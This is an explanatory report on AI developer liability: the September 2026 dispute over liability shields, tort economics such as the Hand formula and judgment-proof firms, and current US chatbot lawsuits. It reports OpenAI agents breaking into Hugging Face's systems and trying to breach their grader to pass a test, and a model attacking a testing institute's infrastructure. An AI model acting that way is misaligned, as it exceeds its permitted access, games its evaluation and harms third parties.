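# Liability Shields for AI Developers and the Argument That Unsafe AI Cannot Be Sold

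## The September 2026 dispute and the terms needed to follow it

A liability shield is any rule that removes, caps or narrows a company's legal duty to pay for the harm it causes. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development and more regulation. Senior US officials replied that the companies actually wanted a liability shield. They also argued that market pressure and the ordinary threat of lawsuits already give AI developers enough reason to make their systems safe. The underlying question is what makes developers spend money on safety.

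### The exchange

The dispute began on Saturday, September 12, with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic is one of a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Amodei argued that these companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. A company pacing itself in this sense would keep training models, but would take adequate time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it had.

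Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI systems had started to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and since roughly the summer this had sped up progress drastically. And in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had attacked another company's computers. The plan that followed has three steps:

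1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the processes that train them. Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
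2. Democratic coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei does not mention liability in any of the three steps he lists. Support came quickly. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*, a roundup for the Associated Press, reported endorsements from Elon Musk and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing would have significant costs but would be worth them.

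David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's lead adviser on AI until March, replied the same Saturday. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow it down by agreeing to do so, without needing anything from the government first. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes the sentence most relevant to liability: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." In the same post, Sacks wrote that companies that warn of catastrophe and then make their preferred rules a condition of slowing down would appear to be blackmailing the public, as Wright (2026) reported in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury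 Secretary Tells Lawmakers*.

On Monday, September 14, Sacks told Bloomberg that companies have a basic obligation to make safe products and should not offer safety in exchange for a waiver of antitrust law or of liability. According to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a report on the interview by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, Sacks was willing to accept some narrow regulation, namely transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. Much of the later argument ignored this concession, which shows that Sacks objected to rules that take the place of lawsuits rather than to all rules.

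On Tuesday, September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the suspicion as fact. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing, Representative Juan Vargas had asked what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent said that the government should not "give these labs a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for," according to *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026). He believes the best guarantee of safety is that those who build AI must answer for what it does. He also warned the committee against regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

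Bessent did not tell the committee which request he meant. The waiver in Amodei's essay was a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors and has nothing to do with compensating people for harm. OpenAI, however, had earlier backed an Illinois bill that would limit liability. Bessent kept to the charge in a CNBC interview covered in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026), where he ruled out any "liability shield" and said of the labs, "They can slow down any time they want to."

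Within two weeks, part of the debate had shifted from whether to reduce the developers' liability to whether to increase it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used a hearing on September 30 to call for new AI regulation and promote a coming bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that this put Hawley at odds with much of his party and the White House.

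### The Hugging Face incident

Almost everyone in the dispute had one event in mind. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. They also tried to break into the system grading them. According to Pringle, their aim was to pass the test. Amodei described them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

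*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI did not recognize its responsibility for the breach until nearly a week afterwards, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had breached several other public services.

The known damage was small. Porcaro called the reported data loss fairly benign because it consisted of answers to a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability. Amodei agreed that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. The damage fell on Hugging Face and the operators of the other services, although OpenAI was running the test for its own purposes.

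Amodei worried that a group of agents with the same disposition and greater ability could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not explain how he arrived at this projection. But there is independent evidence that the behavior was more than one company's accident. Amodei reported similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that a model under test tried to breach the institute's own infrastructure to get answers to an impossible task.

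Courts mostly award compensation for harm that has already happened, so a lawsuit over July's events that covered only the losses would cost OpenAI very little compared with the damage Amodei feared from the next such event.

### The legal terms

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A delivery company whose driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist has to pay the cyclist's hospital bill. Most of the disagreement is about what the injured person must prove to collect.

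To win a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant took less than reasonable care. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to show that a reasonable developer would have watched its agents more closely than OpenAI did. OpenAI's failure to notice the problem for nearly a week would support Hugging Face's case but not prove it.

Strict liability drops that requirement, so the defendant pays however careful it was. A demolition firm that uses explosives pays for the neighbors' broken windows even if it followed every precaution. Porcaro wants American courts to treat advanced AI the same way, as what lawyers call an ultrahazardous activity, because it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove. Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the idea had gained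 support by October, but cautioned that it might not work, could hold back open-source AI (models that anyone may download and run), and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers.

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, such as a car crash caused by faulty brakes. Depending on the place and the kind of defect, it can be strict or close to negligence. Constantin reports that standalone software in the European Union counts as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026. Sacks relies on product liability, but it does not fit the July incident well. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, not serving a customer, and a product liability claim normally requires that somebody has supplied the product, while a negligence claim does not.

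Two ways for a legislature to create a liability shield come up constantly. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. If Congress made a federal AI standard the only standard, for example, a Californian injured by an AI system might lose the right to sue under California law. Preemption can also be narrower, overriding a state's regulations but still allowing lawsuits in the state's courts. A safe harbor protects companies that meet stated conditions. A statute might, for instance, bar certain lawsuits against any developer that publishes a safety plan and follows it.

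An approval process could "supersede" product liability, in Sacks's word, in either of these ways. Congress could forbid state lawsuits over models that a regulator had approved, or it could make approval the condition for protection. It could also require approval without doing either. A driver's license, for example, is a form of government approval, but it does not exempt a driver from paying for a crash. Whether an approval process shields developers therefore depends on whether the statute limits lawsuits.

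Third-party harm is harm to people who neither made nor bought the product, such as smoke drifting from a factory onto nearby houses. Economists call this a negative externality. Hugging Face was in the position of such a third party in July. Talking Points Memo was careful not to side with Sacks, but it considered liability a key issue for this reason. It described the last 25 years of the technology industry as a story of externalities that nobody had properly accounted for.

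Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. An agent is misaligned if, for example, it raises its test score by attacking the grader's computers when its developer wanted it to solve the problems. Misalignment is distinct from capability, so Amodei's projection can keep misalignment roughly as it was in July while increasing capability.

### Three claims that do not stand or fall together

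Critics of the pacing plan often combined three claims. The first is that the companies seek regulation to escape liability, which is a claim about motive. The second is that existing liability is enough to make developers careful, which is about courts and the size of damages. The third is that the market will force developers to solve safety problems anyway, which is about what customers will pay for. Sacks made all three in some form within a few days. Jensen Huang of Nvidia based his case against new laws on market forces, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta cited both liability and the developers' own incentives.

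The AI critic Gary Marcus fully agrees that companies should pay for the damage they do. But in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he objects to commentators on the libertarian right who treat that as an argument against regulation. The conclusion does not follow, and Marcus thinks liability would be pointless without rules suited to AI. He cites the investor Mark Cuban's observation that relying on liability assumes someone can pass new laws for AI or work out how the current ones apply.

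Senator Hawley mocked the executives for wanting an antitrust exemption as a reward for their own warnings, so he plainly shares the suspicion about their motives. Yet he also wants a new statute on liability for AI agents, which suggests he doesn't think existing liability is enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of the companies, but he firmly rejects the claim that unsafe AI cannot be sold. He does not want Amodei to hold so much power over the outcome, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow. He still favors regulation because he thinks unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' money are likely to produce the worst results. Amodei agrees with him on that last point, writing in his essay that commercial incentives can make the risks worse.

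In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) takes the opposite view on motive. He argues that the companies' warnings cannot be a scheme for profit, because their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and because researchers with no stake share the concern. The evidence for the second point includes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. The argument is a good reply to people who think the fear is invented but a weaker one to Bessent, because an executive who sincerely expects a catastrophe has more reason than anyone to want protection from lawsuits over a smaller one.

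The claims depend on each other in one respect. A liability shield makes AI less safe only if the lawsuits it blocks would have changed what developers do. Bessent's complaint about the companies' motives is therefore serious only to the extent that his confidence in liability is justified. If the lawsuits would have failed, or recovered too little to influence developers, refusing the shield preserves very little protection.

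## How liability gives developers a reason to invest in safety

Liability can prevent harm only by making developers expect to pay for it. Economists have a standard model of how that expectation affects spending on safety. The model gives Bessent and Sacks good reason to take lawsuits seriously, but it assumes conditions that often don't hold for AI.

### The accident model

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts with a company that chooses an amount x to spend on care, meaning any precaution that makes an accident less likely. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, although each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm h to other people. The total cost to society is the money spent on care plus the expected harm:

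x + p(x)h

The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. A company that never pays for accidents bears only the cost of care, so it spends nothing on care unless its customers or its managers' consciences push it to. Liability adds the expected harm to the company's own costs. The company then minimizes the same sum as society would, so it chooses x* out of self-interest, and the government doesn't need to know which precautions are right.

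Suppose a system for monitoring AI agents costs a developer $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 0.1% to 0.02%. Expected harm falls from $10 million a year to $2 million, a saving of $8 million. A developer that would have to pay for all of the harm buys the system and is $3 million a year better off on average. It would not spend another $5 million a year to remove the remaining risk, since that would save only $2 million. In the model, this refusal is correct because the aim is to minimize the combined cost of precautions and harm rather than to eliminate accidents.

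### Negligence and the Hand formula

The example so far assumes strict liability. American courts more often apply the negligence rule, which requires a way to decide how much care was reasonable. The best-known test comes from a dispute over a sunken barge.

In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour. She broke loose after a tug's crew had adjusted her lines, drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in her, and sank. Tugs with pumps were close enough to save her, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant had left 21 hours before she broke away. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate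 precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < PL

Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in such a busy harbor, so the owner could not recover all of its losses.

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, the formula compares B with the reduction in expected harm. In the AI example, B is $5 million and the reduction is $8 million, so a developer that skipped the precaution would be negligent and would expect to pay $10 million a year in damages. If it bought the precaution, it would spend $5 million and owe nothing, even if the accident happened anyway. Under ideal conditions, therefore, negligence and strict liability produce the same spending on care. In practice, judges ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done, without giving them the formula.

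The two rules create different incentives for precautions that a court doesn't know about. To apply the negligence rule properly, a court must work out the best level of care and observe what the defendant did, whereas under strict liability it needs to measure only the harm. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which cannot be part of the legal standard because no court can observe it. AI development has many similar precautions. Suppose engineers could discover a training method that costs $1 million a year and cuts the remaining risk from 0.02% to 0.005%. It would save $1.5 million in expected harm, so a developer under strict liability has a reason to look for it. Under negligence the developer already owes nothing, and a court that has never heard of the method will not blame anyone for not using it.

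Strict liability and negligence also differ in how they affect a company's activity level, the economists' term for how widely it uses a risky product. In the example, even a careful developer's product causes $2 million a year in expected harm. The developer pays for that harm under strict liability, but the victims bear it under negligence. Suppose the product is worth $6 million a year before safety costs, all of which goes to the developer. Under negligence, the developer spends $5 million on the precaution, makes $1 million, and releases the product. Under strict liability, it would also pay for the $2 million in harm and lose $1 million, so it would hold the product back or restrict it to safer uses. That is the better outcome because the product costs society $7 million a year, more than it is worth.

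Courts also make mistakes in judging care. A developer that cannot predict what standard a court will apply tends to spend more than x* to reduce its risk of being found liable. One that correctly expects a lax standard spends only enough to meet it.

### When the developer expects to pay less than the full harm

The table shows how much the developer itself saves each year by taking the $5 million precaution in several situations, all under strict liability. Society saves $8 million in every case.

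| Situation | Developer's own saving | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for all of the harm | $8 million | Yes |
| It can pay at most $2 billion | $1.6 million | No |
| Victims can trace only 30% of such harms to it | $2.4 million | No |
| It can pay at most $2 billion, and victims can trace only 30% | $0.48 million | No |
| Another company pays half of the damages | $4 million | No |
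| It pays in full, but five years late and without interest (10% discount rate) | $4.97 million | No |

A company is judgment-proof when it owes more than its assets and insurance can cover. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a company acts as if its liability were no larger than its assets. He imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely. It also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

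The problem is milder under negligence. In the AI example, a developer under strict liability would buy the precaution only if it had at least $6.25 billion in assets, but under negligence $5 billion would be enough. The threshold is lower because the precaution frees a developer from all of its expected damages under negligence, but from only four-fifths of them under strict liability. So although strict liability does more to encourage new precautions, its effect weakens sooner when companies cannot pay.

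*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of this effect, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. In AI, the number of developers the problem affects depends largely on the size of the harm. A company as large as Google could pay a $10 billion judgment, so at that scale the problem mainly concerns smaller developers. Far more of the industry would be unable to pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from a rogue group of agents.

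A legal cap on damages has the same effect as a lack of assets. If Congress limited damages to $2 billion, even the richest developer would save only $1.6 million by buying the precaution. This is the clearest way a liability shield could reduce spending on safety.

### Proving who caused the harm

Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50%. The table assumes that victims can prove three cases in ten. If the evidence in every case instead showed only a 30% probability that the developer caused the harm, the developer would win them all, and liability would give it no reason to take care.

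Shavell's 2005 survey discusses two corrections. Courts can make a defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. They have sometimes used market shares to estimate that probability when victims could not tell whose product had injured them. Alternatively, courts can multiply the damages. If a company pays in only 30% of the cases in which it should, damages of about 3.3 times the harm restore its incentive. But for a $10 billion harm, the judgment would be about $33 billion, which even fewer companies could pay.

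Proof is particularly difficult with AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes this to causal chains that run through opaque algorithmic processes, where nobody can identify a human error. American courts developed strict product liability in the mid-twentieth century partly to spare victims from having to prove a manufacturer's carelessness. But courts have since moved back toward negligence in claims about a product's design, and the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. It is much harder to describe a better version of a neural network with billions of parameters, and show that it would have behaved differently, than to describe a better brake to a jury.

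Developers can also blame the user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a user who jailbreaks a model by tricking it into ignoring its safety restrictions. The developer might argue that the jailbreak broke the chain of causation between its own conduct and the harm. The paper recommends limiting this defense to sophisticated jailbreaks, because a company could otherwise build weak safeguards and escape liability when they failed. Autonomous agents can also make negligence harder to prove, because a claim depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, and an agent's behavior may be hard to predict.

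Some victims never sue because a lawsuit would cost more than they lost. In another of Shavell's examples, a victim loses $100 but would have to spend $200 to sue. The victim doesn't sue, even though the threat of a lawsuit would have led the injurer to spend $1 on a precaution that cut the chance of harm from 100% to 1%. The same could happen if an AI system did a little damage to each of a million people, unless they could combine their claims.

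### Open-weight models and companies in between

A developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that developers can therefore always apply stronger safety measures to closed models. A court that judged open-weight developers by the precautions available for closed models might find every open release careless. If the court instead blamed whoever modified the model, the original developer would have little reason to make it hard to misuse.

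Many products also combine the work of several companies. The same paper gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that the Chinese startup Monica AI built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If such an agent harms someone, a court may have to divide the damages. Shavell found that under strict liability, companies that act independently then take too little care, because each counts only its own share of the damages. A negligence rule avoids this in theory, because if only one company was careless, it must pay all the damages.

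It is hard to predict how a jury would divide the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses mock jurors to test whether people adjust the percentages of fault to reach or avoid a legal threshold, such as the rule in some states that victims who are more than half to blame recover nothing. The paper cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with this rule were less likely to put a victim's share above 50% than juries in states without it. If jurors do adjust blame to suit the outcome, a developer cannot easily work out how much a precaution would reduce its share.

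*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the supply chain mathematically. One provider trains a model and decides how much to spend on making it safe. Several competing firms then negotiate fees for using the model, add their own safety training if they wish, and sell to the public. These firms might be, for example, travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers unqualified legal advice. In the basic version, only these firms are penalized for accidents, through fines or lost reputation. The provider still benefits from safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

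In this model, larger fines increase total investment in safety, which supports the basic case for liability, but they also reduce profits and could slow adoption. The provider may still invest too little, because it captures only part of the value its safety work creates for the firms. Tsoy's formulas also show that as long as the firms do some safety training themselves, a larger fine leads them to do more of it but doesn't change what the provider spends. This is a drawback because the provider's work makes every firm's product safer, while each firm's work improves only its own. Tsoy finds that making the provider liable leads to a similar outcome.

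The model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. It is therefore better evidence about toxic output and bad advice than about agents that attack other companies' computers. It is also theoretical and does not measure how the threat of lawsuits has affected any developer's safety budget.

### Slow courts and very large harms

The framework for private governance accepts that lawsuits will play a useful role, especially where companies deploy AI in products, but considers them unsuitable for frontier development. It argues that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real safety standards, and that the industry would meanwhile face great uncertainty in a field where "every month matters."

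A developer can respond to the threat of a lawsuit years before any verdict, so slow litigation is a weaker objection than it appears. But delay reduces the present value of the damages, as the last row of the table shows. It also leaves developers with few decided cases to learn from about what reasonable care requires.

Even a fast and expert court would make no difference if the harm were large enough. A catastrophe could destroy the developer along with its victims, or leave no court able to enforce a judgment. If a developer expects never to pay damages for such an event, liability gives it no reason to guard against it.

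### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The weaknesses of liability don't prove that regulation would do better. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what the system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. It is also cheap to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must be paid every year. Regulation is better suited to cases where companies could not pay for the harm they cause or might escape being sued. A rule that requires a monitoring system applies to a company with $2 billion as much as to one with $200 billion.

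*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models companies that differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the range, so it has to set one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the least dangerous companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability adjusts to each company's risk, but it is weaker when companies lack the assets to pay for the harm they cause or might escape a lawsuit.

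In his numerical example, the possible harm varies evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. A regulator acting alone should require each company to spend $86.12 on care. The result changes when companies also face lawsuits:

| Company's assets | Chance of being sued | Better method if used alone | Best required spending when both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
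| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When companies have assets of $80,000 or $70,000, combining regulation with liability works better than either method alone. The regulator sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. The minimum can then be lower than under regulation alone, which saves the safer companies money. When companies have assets of $60,000 and an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, none does more than the minimum, so liability adds nothing. Liability alone is best only if every company could pay in full and would always face a lawsuit.

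Shavell concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better, and noted that complying with regulations does not usually protect a company from being sued. On this reasoning, Sacks is right to object to replacing product liability with an approval process, except where liability has become too weak to matter. The same reasoning does not show that product liability makes an approval process unnecessary. Frontier AI has the features that favor regulation, since the possible harms are very large and their causes are hard to trace. It also has the main feature that favors liability, since developers know far more about their models than officials do.

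That last advantage disappears if developers misjudge the danger. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the risk that the companies do not. Companies that underestimate the harm take too little care, even if they could pay for all of it. Those that overestimate it take more care, possibly too much.

The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer also offer an argument for letting regulation displace lawsuits. They assume that both courts and regulators make errors when judging whether a company should have taken a precaution. A company that fears a mistaken verdict may abandon an activity that would have benefited many other people. Blocking lawsuits can then be efficient if the activity's social benefits exceed the expected harm from companies taking too few precautions. This is a serious argument for shielding AI products with large public benefits and modest risks.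 It is much weaker for the most capable models, because people disagree sharply about whether their benefits exceed the expected harm.

Another remedy from Shavell's survey is a tax equal to the expected harm. In the AI example, the developer would pay $10 million a year without the precaution and $2 million with it. A company with only $2 billion could afford the tax, and it would buy the precaution to save $8 million a year. But the tax authority would have to estimate the probability of an accident that may never have happened before.

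### Weil's proposal to punish near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way for courts to charge developers for a catastrophe before it happens. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. His summary of the argument, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two main gaps in American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts have little freedom to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss.

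Like Porcaro, Weil would close the first gap with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. To close the second, he would allow punitive damages for near misses, which are incidents that did limited harm but could easily have become uninsurable catastrophes. He argues in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that nobody could enforce a judgment after such a catastrophe, so courts have to make the developer pay for the risk while it still can.

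Suppose a developer's agents have a 10% chance each year of causing a contained incident and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. Under ordinary damages, a developer with $2 billion would expect to pay only $200,000 of that, because it can't pay more than it has. If courts instead added $1 billion in punitive damages to every contained incident, the developer would have enough money to pay the award, and its expected payments would rise to the full $100 million a year. July's break-in at Hugging Face, which did little damage, would be a natural test case.

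The proposal could encourage companies to prevent contained incidents while ignoring the risk of catastrophe. In the example, a filter that halved the number of contained incidents would save the developer $50 million a year in punitive damages, even if it did not reduce the larger risk. Weil conceded this in a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answered that damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that an incident would lead to large punitive damages only if preventing incidents of that kind would also make the catastrophe less likely. This is sensible in principle but hard for a court to apply. Judge Hand needed only a rough idea of the chance that a barge would break loose in a crowded harbor, whereas a court applying Weil's formula would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster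 and how much a particular precaution would change it. If its estimate were ten times too high, the developer would pay ten times too much and might withhold useful products.

The scheme also depends on near misses. Weil accepts that it would work poorly if the people running AI companies expected few of them. For instance, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand if an AI system behaved well until it was capable of doing enormous damage.

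Other scholars would give lawsuits a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central policy problem of frontier AI. He has since added to his plan but kept liability at its center. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he gave in February lists strict liability, punitive damages and a requirement to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow.

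Weil shares Bessent's belief that liability should be the main safeguard, but he does not think current American law provides that safeguard. He says that his account of the law's limits is largely uncontested among legal scholars and that his remedies are much more controversial.

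## Who can be sued for AI harm under current law

Bessent and Sacks were defending current law, so their argument depends on who could win a case against an AI developer today. American judges have let several suits over chatbots go ahead, mostly from users' families. People harmed by an AI system they never used would find it harder to win, and a business whose only loss is financial may have no case.

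### What a plaintiff must prove in the United States

State law governs most injury claims, so the details vary. In a negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to prove four things:

- Duty: the developer had a legal obligation to take care to avoid this kind of harm.
- Breach: it took less care than was reasonable.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened otherwise, and was a foreseeable enough result.
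- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

In a strict product liability claim, the plaintiff proves a defect in the product instead of a breach.

The plaintiff in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no legal obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law usually requires people to take care that their own conduct doesn't injure others, but seldom requires them to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The plaintiff's position is therefore stronger if the court treats ChatGPT's answers as OpenAI's own conduct.

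Plaintiffs also want courts to treat chatbots as products. According to slides from George Mason University (2026), a large and demanding body of law would then apply, including strict liability in most states. A person injured by a service usually has to prove negligence. Courts have traditionally not applied product liability to information. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after trusting a published guide.

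A chatbot resembles both the guidebook and a machine, and the first major ruling on the question separated the ideas it expresses from its design. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personas. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, the company's founders, and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She denied almost all of the defendants' motions to dismiss, and the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group on Garcia's side, celebrated the decision.

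The ruling is well known, but it has limited weight as precedent. Conway decided only that the case could continue, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court considered the question. Trial judges do not bind one another, and they disagree about whether product liability law covers software. In October 2023, a Los Angeles judge dismissed product liability claims against social media companies but let a negligence claim proceed. Three weeks later, a San Diego judge's tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023) let a strict liability claim over the Uber app proceed because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app was a product, though they would still have to support that allegation with evidence.

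### The chatbot injury cases

The most closely watched case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Ordinary customer expectations are one of California's two tests for a defective design, and this test has a great advantage for plaintiffs in AI cases because they don't have to describe a better neural network to the jury. Under the other test, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's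 benefits outweigh its risks. The Raines can still point to an alternative design. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI could already block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI disputes causation. In a passage of its court answer quoted by AEI, a think tank, the company says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis lines, loved ones and other help more than 100 times. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company's other defenses include misuse of the product and a limit on its liability. A jury could take the referrals as support for OpenAI's defense, or as evidence that the system repeatedly detected the danger and kept the conversation going.

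The parents of another user, Zane Shamblin, object to particular features of ChatGPT. One of their allegations, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), is that ChatGPT displayed a message saying a human was taking over the conversation when no human did. This allegation fits Judge Conway's distinction well because it concerns how the product works, regardless of the ideas it expresses.

In February 2026, a judge brought *Raine* and similar cases together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026). The National Law Review counted twelve cases. Coordination puts them before one judge, who can settle common questions such as whether ChatGPT is a product. Four more people sued on October 14, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

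A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling has little to do with AI, since Seeborg was rejecting OpenAI's argument that the case should give way to a parallel one in state court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

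These cases put pressure on developers through legal costs, bad publicity and the risk of a large verdict. But a settlement or a refusal to dismiss doesn't show developers how much care the law requires. The cases mostly concern what a chatbot told a vulnerable user, and no ruling so far establishes who pays when an AI agent attacks a stranger's computers.

### How a developer can defeat a claim

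A developer's simplest defense is its contract with the user, because terms of service can cap what the user may recover or require private arbitration instead of a trial. American courts are reluctant to enforce such caps when someone has died or been physically injured, and the terms are even harder to enforce against Adam Raine's family because he was a minor. Businesses that buy access to a model have less protection, since courts generally hold companies to the limits they agree to. A contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, so this defense fails against most third parties.

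Third parties face a different obstacle, the economic loss rule. It generally prevents people from recovering in negligence or product liability for financial losses that don't result from an injury to them or damage to their property. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied the rule to local businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak outside Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from the area. The businesses could not recover in negligence because the gas had not injured their owners or damaged their property.

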